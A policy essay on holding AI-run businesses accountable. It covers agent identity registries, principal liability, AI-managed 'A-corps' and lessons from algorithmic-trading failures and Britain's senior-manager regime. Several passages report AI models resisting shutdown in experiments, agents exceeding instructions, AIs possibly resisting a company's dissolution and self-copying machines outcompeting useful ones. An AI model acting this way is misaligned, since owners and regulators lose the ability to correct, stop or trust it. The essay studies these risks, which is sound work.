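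The burden on honest businesses could be small. Arbel and colleagues compare verification to a web browser's check of a site's identity, which takes a fraction of a second. A merchant would not normally learn the principal's name, just as a shop that accepts a payment card doesn't see the bank's records on the cardholder. They also mention a lighter mandate limited to high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. This would be easier to pass but would probably not cover the factory's contract with the charger company.

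Of these designs, only a mandate on both sides adequately addresses the problem of the factory that never checks. It would not solve the problem of shell companies, and a counterparty outside the country that is paid in cryptocurrency might ignore it.

### Whether the principal should answer for everything an agent does

Even when an AI agent can be traced perfectly to its principal, a court must still decide whether the principal has to pay. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent that enters into a contract to have a registered human or entity that is legally accountable for all of its actions, but they think this rule raises serious legal and incentive problems.

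The legal problem is that few areas of law hold people responsible for things they could not foresee or avoid. Strict product liability comes close, since a manufacturer can owe damages without being at fault, but even it has exceptions for unforeseeable behaviour by consumers and for outside causes. Under agency law, which governs people who act for others, a principal is responsible only for acts that it authorised or led outsiders to believe it had authorised.

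AI agents strain these limits because people increasingly give them general instructions. If a user tells an agent to "go make $1 million", it is hard to say which contracts the user authorised. Hadfield and Koh also doubt that users will have reliable technical ways to control what an agent can do. They expect that new rules on liability and agency will be needed and will change AI developers' incentives. For example, if users bore every loss, developers would have less reason to make their agents controllable, although users might pay more for agents that were.

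Blycha and colleagues answer part of the objection well. Courts ask whether a person could foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it happened. Several agents have publicly exceeded their instructions, so anyone who deploys one ought to know it might do the same. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and cannot excuse the person who deployed it.

There is also an economic reason to hold principals liable for harm they could not have prevented. Suppose an agent earns its principal $20,000 a year but has a 2% chance each year of causing $2 million of damage, and no precaution would help. The expected damage is $40,000 a year, so society would be better off without the agent. A principal who is liable only for preventable harm will run it anyway, while one who is liable for all harm will switch it off. The principal only has to decide whether running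 the agent is worth the overall risk, which doesn't require predicting what the agent will do.

This works only if the principal can pay or has to buy insurance. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could hinder the use of AI agents if businesses had no practical way to manage the exposure, such as insurance. In this example, a fair premium would be at least $40,000 and would rightly force the business to close. The warning is stronger for useful agents, if insurers charge far more than the true risk justifies.

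A registry could reduce disputes over an agent's authority. Arbel and colleagues suggest recording each agent's permissions publicly, so that a counterparty could see, for example, that an agent may spend up to $10,000. A larger order would fail verification, much as a card payment above the cardholder's limit is declined. A factory that accepted a $40,000 order from that agent could not then claim to have believed it was authorized, and the principal could not claim to have secretly set a lower limit than the registered one.

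Making a principal liable for everything an agent does is therefore easier to defend than it first seems, but mostly as a way to compensate victims and discourage reckless deployment. It does little to help the principal direct the agent, because the principal knows no more about a particular order than before.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI's action and a human principal "thin" identity. They think the law needs thin identity but will also have to influence AI agents themselves. To do that, the law needs "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into distinct, lasting agents with coherent goals.

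In one analogy, an AI agent is like a Walmart employee who commits murder. It would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable, because the company often cannot know what an employee is planning, while the employee can prevent the crime by not committing it. AI agents also make decisions that no human reviews, and reviewing every decision would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Even a principal who is easy to identify may be abroad, dead or unable to pay.

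Penalties have to fall on the right agent, which Arbel and colleagues illustrate with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If the authorities always punish Anna for Betty's misbehavior, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If each twin is content as long as either succeeds, punishing only one also fails, because the other carries on for both. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

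It is hard to know whether seventeen copies of an AI model share one goal or each pursues the task in its own instructions. Researchers cannot yet reliably determine a model's goals from its internal workings, and copies that behave alike may have different goals.

The A-corp is their solution to this problem. Identified humans own it and AIs run it. Delaware's AIC, by contrast, would always have an entity as its sole owner. An AI manager holds a secure digital key and can give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority to make purchases of up to $100. The law treats anything done with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act, so the factory would sue the A-corp no matter how many copies were involved or whether two of them had merged. The same rule would presumably apply to a thief with a stolen key, which would be hard on the A-corp but would give it a strong reason to guard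 the key.

*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same three scholars, applies this to Argentina's bill. They agree with making automated companies pay for the harm their agents cause, but say victims may be unable to tell which company's agents were involved. They call the word "Automated" in a company's name "a label, not a leash". They think registration, disclosure of owners and revocable credentials would provide the missing control, and would also answer Yuval Noah Harari's fear of giving AI access to economic and political systems. These measures do not meet Harari's other demand, for a person whom the state can jail, because the A-corp's owners could be as remote from its decisions as any shareholder.

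### The selection argument for A-corps

An A-corp would solve the thick problem only if the AIs inside it behaved like a single agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that this would happen without anyone having to inspect the AIs' goals:

1. An AI agent needs resources to pursue any goal, above all the computing power it runs on.
2. It holds those resources through an A-corp, so anything that costs the A-corp money also sets back the agent's goal.
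3. The AI with the key will therefore give broad powers only to AIs that it is confident share its goals, and narrow powers to the rest.
4. It will sometimes be wrong. A-corps whose AIs work against each other will waste their assets and fail.
5. The survivors will act as coherent agents. They will take care not to harm others, because paying damages would leave them with less to spend on their goals.

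This argument is ingenious because it relies on competition for sorting that philosophers and engineers cannot do. Ordinary firms also work similarly. Founders share control with people they trust, and a stock clerk who does not share the founders' vision can do little damage.

The argument assumes that AI agents have goals stable enough for competition to select among them. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change, which is some evidence that they respond to incentives. But Hadfield and Koh cite research from 2025 that casts doubt on whether such models have stable preferences. An agent that responds sensibly to a penalty today may have a different goal next month, after an update or new instructions. Models have improved quickly since that research, but more capable models do not necessarily have more stable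 goals.

The second step also depends on law. If an agent can buy computing power anonymously or steal it, losing the A-corp's assets only inconveniences it. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers to prefer customers they can sue, and they want registration to become compulsory eventually. The market's sorting therefore works well only once a mandate has closed off the alternatives.

The last step assumes that coherent companies will also be careful, but a company can pursue a goal single-mindedly and still neglect other people's safety.

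A simple model starts with 100 A-corps, all perfectly coherent. Fifty are careful and earn $100,000 a year each. The other 50 skip safety checks and earn $130,000, but each has a 2% chance every year of an accident that destroys far more than the company owns and wipes it out. After five years, about 45 of the careless companies survive, and together they hold about $29 million, against $25 million for the careful ones. The careful group takes about 13 years to catch up, by which time 11 or 12 careless companies have caused a disaster. The model leaves out new companies, which would probably copy whichever kind was richer.

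The careless companies are also responding rationally to liability, for the same reason that an AIC's owner might skip a safety check. If a company saves $30,000 a year by accepting a 2% risk of losing everything, the saving exceeds the expected loss until the company has about $1.5 million to lose, or somewhat less if it counts future profits. Arbel and colleagues are open to letting courts reach owners more often, or even to ending limited liability for A-corps, if experience shows that owners need more exposure, but the example suggests that lawmakers should not wait for that experience.

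Hadfield and Koh describe a bleaker model of selection, by the economists Ely and Szentes. In it, machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and buyers cannot always tell them from machines that work properly. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. The model is deliberately stark, and A-corps would have human owners who could object if they received nothing. But it shows that competition can favour whatever spreads fastest, even if it is useless to people.

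### Whether AI-run firms with their own goals help human direction

A stable A-corp would give the factory a lasting defendant with assets, and a regulator could revoke one credential instead of pursuing thousands of copies. Arbel and colleagues also see safety benefits, since agents with a lawful way to gather resources have less to gain from going rogue, and A-corps that profit from trade have a reason to help stop rogue agents.

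The human owner of a successful A-corp may have little say in what it does. Arbel and colleagues discuss what happens when the company's AI manager wants something the owner does not. The owner could take out the assets and wind the company up. But if the company is doing well, the owner has a financial reason to keep it going, and might rationally let the AIs spend some of its money on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

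An A-corp could also become harder to dissolve. Arbel and colleagues want AIs to treat the A-corp's survival as their own, which might make an agent less likely to resist a routine shutdown of one copy while the company continues. But it would also give the AIs a reason to resist the company's dissolution, which is the owner's last means of control. In the shutdown experiments on OpenAI's o3 and other models, those that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again.

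Arbel and colleagues answer the charge that A-corps would gradually take power from people by arguing that AI will earn a growing share of income with or without them, and that without them much of it may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, bar them from critical sectors, or let them grow only as they built a record of trustworthiness. These are reasonable policies, but they depend on voters and legislators keeping control of companies that would have money and goals of their own. They also shift control from the individual firm to the state. Thick identity seems like a step backwards for the narrower aim of keeping a person in charge of each business.

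Deven Desai and Mark Riedl reject that step. Their 2025 paper *Responsible AI Agents*, as Arbel and colleagues summarise it, argues that existing technical and commercial infrastructure already constrains problematic behaviour by agents, and that responsibility should stay with humans and the firms that deploy them. This fits ordinary commerce well, because the charger company's agent needs a bank, an online marketplace and a delivery firm, any of which can cut it off. It fits less well where an agent does not need such services, or where a bank has no reason to object, as with the payment to the factory. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu also doubt that personhood is necessary for accountability, and warn that people might use it to shift their own liability onto an agent.

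An identifier could do more to support human direction without giving the agent any legal standing. The register would have to name a living person as well as the principal, and record a spending limit that only that person could raise. If the law required the factory to check the register, a $40,000 order from an agent with a $10,000 limit would fail until that person approved it. The designs already include most of these features, but in an A-corp the AI manager grants the permissions, and the August proposal doesn't require anyone to check them. The person could still approve the order without reading it, but they would at least be asked before the chargers left the factory.

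## Registered algorithms and named staff in securities trading

Securities markets already give some software a registered identity and link named staff to it. In algorithmic trading, a program decides things such as when to buy or sell a security, at what price and in what quantity, with little or no human intervention. Europe, the United States and India each regulate these programs differently. Some of the programs, or the controls around them, have failed at great expense, and those cases show what regulators could find out afterwards and whom they punished.

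### What a transaction report identifies

Investment firms in the EU must report their trades to a regulator, and Britain kept this system when it left. *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, a rule from Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires a firm to give any algorithm that makes an investment decision a designation unique to its code or trading strategy. If several people make the decision, the firm must determine who has primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. A companion FCA rule, *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction*, covers the person or algorithm that chose the trading venue or other conditions of the trade.

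Suppose a London firm is trading with its own money, and one of its algorithms decides to buy 50,000 shares in a supermarket chain while another chooses the exchange. The firm's report of the trade will contain both algorithms' designations. A supervisor who suspects the first algorithm of manipulating prices can search for other trades with the same designation and look for a pattern. If the firm had been trading for a client, the report would also identify the client, using a name and date of birth for a person or a standard code for a company.

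This should help to detect market abuse, which is the rule's purpose, but the firm's report in this example contains no human name, because the rules require the firm to identify either a person or an algorithm, and algorithms made both decisions. To find a human, the supervisor has to ask the firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to set out clear lines of accountability for their trading algorithms. Britain also has a certification regime, separate from its regime for senior executives, under which firms must certify the staff who approve algorithms for use or monitor their compliance. The regulator therefore relies on each firm to judge its own staff.

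The designation applies to the code or strategy, so 50 copies of one algorithm would apparently share it. This largely avoids the copying problem in proposals for AI agent identifiers. It works because a trading strategy is fairly stable and belongs to one firm. By contrast, thousands of businesses might run agents on the same AI model with different instructions, and it is unclear which of those agents should count as one algorithm.

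### Registering the developer or the broker

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokers. Its notice *SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons* describes a rule, in effect since January 2017, for staff who work on share-trading algorithms. Anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying such an algorithm, or who supervises that work from day to day, must pass an exam and register as a securities trader. FINRA wants each firm to have at least one person who understands both the trading strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the result complies with the rules.

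A junior developer on the team does not normally have to register. Changing the index that a strategy tracks generally counts as a significant modification, but changing its data supplier generally does not. If a firm buys an off-the-shelf algorithm and does not modify it, nobody at the firm has to register as its designer, but the person who monitors its performance must be registered. The firm also remains responsible for what the algorithm does.

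An equivalent rule would probably treat the charger company's agent as an off-the-shelf product. The founder could avoid registering as a designer, but someone qualified would have to monitor the agent. This would improve on Delaware's draft, which doesn't require the member's representative to monitor anything, but the monitor might still not see the factory order before the agent paid for it.

India's framework puts more weight on the broker. The Securities and Exchange Board of India issued it in February 2025 as SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). It concerns members of the public who trade through an API, a connection that lets their software send orders to a broker's system. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva's *SEBI’s New Regulatory Framework for Retail Algorithmic Trading* sets out the main provisions:

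- Every algorithmic order that arrives through a broker's API must carry a unique identifier issued by the stock exchange.
- The broker is the principal, and the company that supplies the algorithm is its agent.
- Investors who write their own algorithms must register them with the exchange once they exceed a set number of orders per second.

This arrangement is closer to an AI-run business than the other two, because the people using the software don't have to be professionals. It makes a licensed broker the principal, and the broker can check the supplier and cut it off. But the broker is usually a company rather than an accountable human.

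SEBI planned to start the framework in August 2025, then moved the date to October after brokers and algorithm suppliers objected. On 30 September it extended the timetable again (SEBI, 2025). The framework appears to be operating now. By June 2026 the website of the National Stock Exchange (NSE) was directing brokers who wanted to offer algorithms to retail investors to its implementation standards.

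### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American markets regulator, describes one of the worst failures in automated trading in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to trading venues. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signalled to the function that an order was complete, and it never retested the function.

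On 1 August the new system's signal activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. SMARS generated about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Staff had several chances to prevent or limit this. An internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, and exceeding it did not stop any orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers began to malfunction too.

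Knight's chief executive had already signed a certificate about its risk controls in March 2012. An SEC rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that these controls comply with the rule, but because of a drafting error he did not notice, he certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had given him similar signed statements beforehand.

Correct wording would have made no difference, because the chief executive believed he was certifying full compliance. The reviews supporting his certification had never covered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. He was not a nominee, since he had the power to demand better controls and presumably had a great deal to lose, but he lacked the information he needed to make his signature meaningful. Accountability can therefore be ceremonial even when the person named is sincere and in charge.

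The SEC thought a simple procedure, such as having a second technician check the installation, could have prevented the disaster. FINRA's later registration rule would probably not have covered the technician who missed the server, since it excludes people who only integrate an algorithm into a firm's systems. The rule would have covered whoever was primarily responsible for developing SMARS, and that person might have insisted on a check.

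### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a quick check did not reveal the mistake because a data feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1. The field the trader looked at therefore showed minus 58 million, which was the expected figure apart from the sign.

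A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that the system allowed traders to override. Another box gave the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The FCA's figures show what happened to the order:

| What happened | Share orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
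| Fixed limits in the order-entry system stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended orders as they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained live until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold shares before the cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Software stopped about 94% of the order by value. The part that got through coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a European share index within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

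Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, a law firm's commentary, says the manual controls failed to catch what the automated systems had missed. This is fair to Citigroup's monitoring teams but a little harsh on the trader. At 09:07 the trader saw a growing negative position on a risk screen where there should have been a positive one, and went back to find the mistake. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10, about 14 minutes after it had started trading.

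The monitoring teams did much worse. The desk that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of British banks, the monitoring system showed that these alerts all came from a single desk and trader. The covering desk could have identified the trader by looking at the screen, but instead it called other traders and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software had filtered out most of the suspension alerts, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

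A fixed limit on the total value of a basket would have blocked the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but nobody had introduced it in London. The PRA had raised concerns about the firm's controls since 2018, and Citigroup's own auditors had found weaknesses too.

Limits also need protection from the people they restrict. The PRA found that traders in another part of the business changed one maximum order size 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. The same problem would arise if a business owner could raise an AI agent's spending limit whenever it got in the way.

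### Who was held to account

According to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight agreed to pay $12 million. That was less than 3% of its trading loss. The SEC's order penalises only the firm, not the chief executive for his certificate or the technician for missing the server.

Citigroup's London company paid much more relative to its loss. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic-trading rules. Germany's regulator fined a sister company almost €13 million. Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024) reports that the regulator held that company responsible even though it had outsourced its monitoring to London. No regulator appears to have announced a penalty against an individual.

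Citigroup described the episode as "an individual error" that it had corrected within minutes, according to Banking Dive. The regulators were right to concentrate on the controls rather than the trader. People will always type numbers into the wrong box, and punishing this trader would have done little to prevent similar errors. The case for penalising whoever should have introduced the missing limit in London is stronger, if one person had that job, but the published notices do not identify anyone who did.

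In both cases, registration and identification helped investigators far more than they helped anyone intervene. Regulators reconstructed events down to a particular server and, in Citigroup's case, to the second. But the firms paid the money, and most of the useful intervention came from automatic limits or the trader who had made the mistake.

It is harder to say whether registering people makes them behave better. FINRA expected that registration could help reduce or prevent problematic conduct, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *New FINRA registration requirement for algo traders*. FINRA's notice gives reasons for the rule but no measurements of its effect. Neither case tests this, because Knight's failure came more than four years before the rule and Citigroup's was in London. The requirement also began on the same day for every firm, so there is no obvious comparison group. Researchers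 could compare firms that build algorithms with firms that buy them, but the two groups probably differ in many other ways.

### What an open market of AI-run businesses lacks

Trading firms had unusually good conditions for this kind of regulation but still had expensive failures. Conditions at AI-run businesses would usually be worse.

Brokers need a licence, and the SEC treats them as gatekeepers who must control the risks of every order they send. A regulator knows who they are before anything goes wrong and can threaten to take away their licence. The charger company doesn't need a licence to buy from a factory, so if it ignored a rule about registering its agent, a regulator might not learn about the company until after the fires.

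Share orders also pass through a small number of venues, which can refuse them. In 2018 an exchange rejected a Citigroup order because it exceeded a €20 million limit. In 2021 a faulty Citigroup program sent more than a million orders in half an hour, and the exchange noticed and told the firm. The 2018 rejection led to a $2.7 million loss for Citigroup, because the order was half of a matched purchase and sale and staff resubmitted only part of the purchase in time. Still, the exchanges had the power and a reason to object, whereas an AI agent can try another factory if one rejects its order.

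Automatic stops work well in trading because so much of the danger can be measured. A computer can compare an order's size with the usual trading volume, or suspend the order when the price moves by 5%. Somebody still has to choose the right threshold. Citigroup raised one from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic and did not review it for two years. Spending limits would be fairly easy to apply to AI-run businesses, but they would not catch a dangerous product bought at an ordinary price.

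Trading algorithms also have much narrower tasks than the charger company's agent. FINRA's examples include programs that divide large orders or follow an index, and a qualified person can understand what such a program is for. The agent's behaviour might change when its owner rewrites one sentence of its instructions or the developer updates the model. Regulators who modelled a rule on FINRA's would have to decide whether either change is a significant modification. If every new instruction counted, the business would constantly need a registered person, but if none did, that person might know very little about what the agent was doing.

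Trading firms also suffer much of the harm from their own mistakes. Knight's error moved share prices and gave some other investors worse deals, but Knight itself lost $460 million, a loss it had a strong reason to avoid. The charger company's owners would suffer little of the harm from the fires. Regulators of AI-run businesses would therefore have to rely more on outside enforcement than securities regulators do.

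India's approach may be the easiest to adapt, because many AI agents need a bank or an online marketplace just as a retail trader needs a broker. The law could require banks and marketplaces to identify each agent they connect and to enforce limits that the business cannot raise alone. It could also hold them partly responsible for each agent. A bank could then stop a payment of an unusual size, but someone who understood the product would still have to judge the chargers.

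## Named senior managers in British finance

Securities regulators can trace an order to an algorithm, but they often have to ask the firm which person was in charge of it. Since March 2016, Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required banks to tell their regulators in advance which executive runs each part of the business. The regulators can fine an executive who does not take reasonable care in running that part. The regime now also covers insurers and most other financial firms. It is probably the fullest attempt anywhere to make named people answer for what an organisation does.

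### Origins in the 2008 crisis

The regime grew out of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a cross-party inquiry that reported in 2013. The commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) cites the commission's view that nobody is accountable unless a specific individual is.

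Regulators already had to approve many individuals under an older system, the Approved Persons Regime. HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015) lists the commission's criticisms of it. The older system mainly checked people once, at entry. It covered too many of them, about 35,000 at banks and large investment firms alone, and left unclear which senior person was responsible for what. Regulators could punish someone who had broken a professional standard or been knowingly involved in a firm's breach, but they had difficulty punishing an executive who had stayed uninformed. Mark Garnier, an MP who had served on the commission, said the old rules had pushed senior managers to keep themselves ignorant of what went on in their own institutions, according to Hansard's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [Lords]* (2016).

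This kind of ignorance is even easier to maintain when an AI runs the business. The founder of the charger company only has to leave the agent's records unopened, whereas a banker had to avoid asking colleagues awkward questions.

### From approval to reasonable steps

A bank that wants to appoint a new head of operations must first make sure she is honest, competent and financially sound, and collect references covering the past six years. It then asks the regulators to approve her and sends them a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what she will be accountable for, including the bank's internal operations and technology. The regulators also list particular duties that the bank must assign to a senior manager, such as overseeing its approach to outsourcing. A firm-wide responsibilities map shows how the statements fit together, so any gap between two executives' jobs should be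 visible before it causes a problem.

Once in post, she must take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the bank is under effective control and follows the rules. She can delegate, but she must choose and supervise her delegates carefully. When the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can fine or ban her if they show that she did not do what somebody in her position could reasonably have done. They do not have to show that she knew about the breach. A separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison, covers senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail, but prosecutors do not appear to have used it.

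Each year, firms must certify less senior staff who could do serious harm, including those who approve trading algorithms. These staff don't need the regulators' approval, which lets the regulators concentrate on fewer people. The PRA oversaw about 7,850 senior management roles in 2020, compared with nearly 14,800 under the old system.

The approval process is less strict than it sounds. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, and firms withdrew 98. The PRA interviews about 5% of candidates and had never formally rejected anyone. Some of the withdrawals probably amounted to rejections, since a firm can withdraw an application when it sees that the PRA will refuse it.

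If the charger company needed this kind of approval, the founder's statement of responsibilities would list purchasing among her responsibilities. She would not have to approve every order, so an agent could still run the business. But she could not defend herself simply by saying that the agent had chosen the factory.

### How the government abandoned the reversed burden of proof

Under the tougher original plan, set out in a 2013 Act, a senior manager would have been liable for a breach in her area unless she could show she had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Venkata (2016) points out in *A change of heart* that the commission had strongly recommended this reversal of the normal burden of proof, and that the government, the PRA and the FCA had all supported it. In October 2015, the Treasury announced that the regulators would instead have to prove that the manager had failed to take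 such steps. The Treasury kept the reversal from taking effect when the regime started in March 2016, and Parliament removed it from the law later that year.

The Treasury mainly argued that the reversal would be disproportionate for small firms and for credit unions that rely on volunteers as managers. It was extending the regime from banking to the rest of the financial industry, including an estimated 42,000 consumer credit firms. Harriett Baldwin, the minister in charge of the bill, told MPs that keeping the reversal only for banks would raise questions of fairness and competition.

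Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, told a parliamentary committee that the reversal was leading towards a "tick-box regime" and that it raised legal questions about human rights. He feared that a successor might have to admit that the regulators could not enforce it.

Labour opposed the change. Andrew Tyrie, who had chaired the commission, said the regulators' support for the change had surprised several members of his committee, and that many of them might have reached a different view without it. Board Agenda, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that banks had held high-level meetings with the Bank of England about the reversal about a week before the announcement.

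Bailey's argument seems stronger than the Treasury's. Parliament could have exempted small firms and kept the reversal for large banks, whose failures do far more damage. But a rule that courts might strike down would not have deterred anyone for long.

The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. If emails show that a manager ignored three warnings, she loses under either rule. If nobody can establish what she did, she would have lost under the 2013 rule but wins under the current one. The 2013 rule might therefore look attractive for AI-run businesses, where the founder may be the only person who knows how closely she watched the agent. It would also give her a reason to keep records of her oversight, although an agent could write records of reviews she had barely carried out.

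### What firms and regulators report

The PRA itself produced the most detailed evaluation. In early 2020 it sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% thought the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better, as did 96% of the teams that administer it. Fewer senior managers, 83%, reported an improvement in their own working practices and those of immediate colleagues. Half of the firms said the industry had become more averse to risk, which some attributed partly to uncertainty about what they were supposed to document.

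These answers are weak evidence because the respondents were responsible for making the regime work and were reporting to the regulator that supervises them. The PRA acknowledges this problem and advises caution. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of about 1,500 firms, but this matters less. With a random sample of 120, a result of 95% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Even if all 20 firms that did not reply had disagreed, the figure would still have been about 81%. A larger survey would have produced much the same result, because its respondents would have had the same reason to answer favourably.

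A survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is more informative because it covers employees' views of their bosses. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation take responsibility, especially if things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the mix of employees surveyed changed over those years, and the survey had no comparison group of people working outside the regime.

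No published study appears to have made that comparison. The regime's staggered start would have allowed one, since banks joined in March 2016 and most firms that only the FCA supervises joined in December 2019. A researcher could have compared complaints about banks' mortgages with complaints about other lenders' mortgages over that period.

About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said in 2019 that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. When they write to a bank about a serious risk, they increasingly ask it to name the senior manager who will deal with the problem. Sam Woods, who runs the PRA, said in 2018 that supervisors would ask "which senior manager is on the hook". Naming a manager gives that person a reason to act before any harm occurs. Punishing people afterwards does this only indirectly.

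Punishment has been rare. In the first four and a half years, firms told the PRA about only 16 cases of disciplinary action against senior managers for breaching the conduct rules, or roughly one a year for every 2,200 roles. The PRA called this number modest. It had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, and the cases it had brought mostly concerned standards that predated the regime. Sheen reports in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*, citing a freedom-of-information request, that the FCA had opened 34 investigations under the regime and completed one successful enforcement action. That was presumably the 2018 fine on Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for his own attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower rather than for a failure to supervise.

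These counts are several years old, and there have been more cases since, but they give a sense of scale. One fine in nearly five years across 7,850 roles is a chance of about 1 in 39,000 per role per year. If the fine were £116,600, the expected cost would be about £3 a year, which is too little to make anyone reorganise a department. If managers did change their behaviour, they were probably thinking about what would happen to them after a serious failure, including years under investigation and the end of a career, or they found it helpful to know what their job was. The low count is also consistent with managers not fearing the regime.

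The regime already covered Citigroup's London company at the time of its $444 billion order, so the regulators that fined the company should have been able to look up which senior manager was responsible for the missing limit.

### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

The most instructive case for AI-run businesses involves a manager who relied on systems other people built and ran. TSB, a British bank with about five million customers, was still using the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, when the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015. TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform, which Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and operate.

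Carlos Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB in October 2015 as chief information officer. His statement of responsibilities covered the bank's technology and the management of the migration. He was also responsible for the bank's outsourcing relationship with SABIS. SABIS planned to use 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work.

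TSB had warnings before the main migration. It moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and all of them ran into problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the defects and that recovery had been too slow. The same month, the chief risk officer told the board in a report that TSB still could not see all the risks in what SABIS would provide. TSB postponed the migration it had planned for November 2017, partly because Abarca urged it to.

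The PRA's notice sets out how the bank then satisfied itself that SABIS was ready:

1. On 4 April 2018, SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready.
2. On 5 April, it wrote to Abarca that three had confirmed and that it expected the fourth to do so. Some tests were unfinished, but it felt comfortable that they would reveal no cause for concern.
3. On 10 April, the fourth confirmation arrived. Nearly all of these assurances carried caveats about outstanding tasks or tests.
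4. On 17 April, Abarca signed an attestation for the board. One paragraph said that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation could be relied upon.
5. On 18 April, the board considered a 972-page memorandum that contained Abarca's paragraph but not the letter from SABIS.

TSB moved its customers that weekend. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully. Going back to the Lloyds system was practically impossible.

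The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. He should have had TSB formally reassess SABIS after the early services went wrong. He should also have found out whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances or just passed them on, and asked for an updated confirmation once the remaining tests were complete. The letters he relied on were partly statements of good intention, but he treated them as evidence that the work was done. It was also not enough that the suppliers' contracts complied with the PRA's rules.

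Some facts favour Abarca. The outstanding tests mentioned in the SABIS letter were finished by 17 April. External consultants had written more than 40 reports on the programme, and TSB's risk and audit teams were also checking it. The failures came largely from faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and the PRA does not demonstrate that harder questions would have exposed them. Abarca settled the case, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. But the finding still seems fair, because the board had to make an irreversible decision and it was his job to tell the board whether the supplier was ready.

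The PRA did not accuse him of dishonesty or recklessness. It set his fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, or £116,600, then reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled. The fine equalled between five and six weeks' pay and came five years after the failure. TSB had paid the two regulators £48.65 million, according to a PRA news release. TSB's other executives do not appear to have received fines.

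The PRA wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", and the same reasoning would apply to delegating to an AI agent. Suppose the founder of the charger company asks her agent whether the new factory meets safety standards, and the agent replies that it expects the certificate next week. By the standard applied to Abarca, she should ask to see the certificate and find out who issued it, though she would not have to test the chargers herself. She should also be more suspicious if the agent has been wrong about a supplier before.

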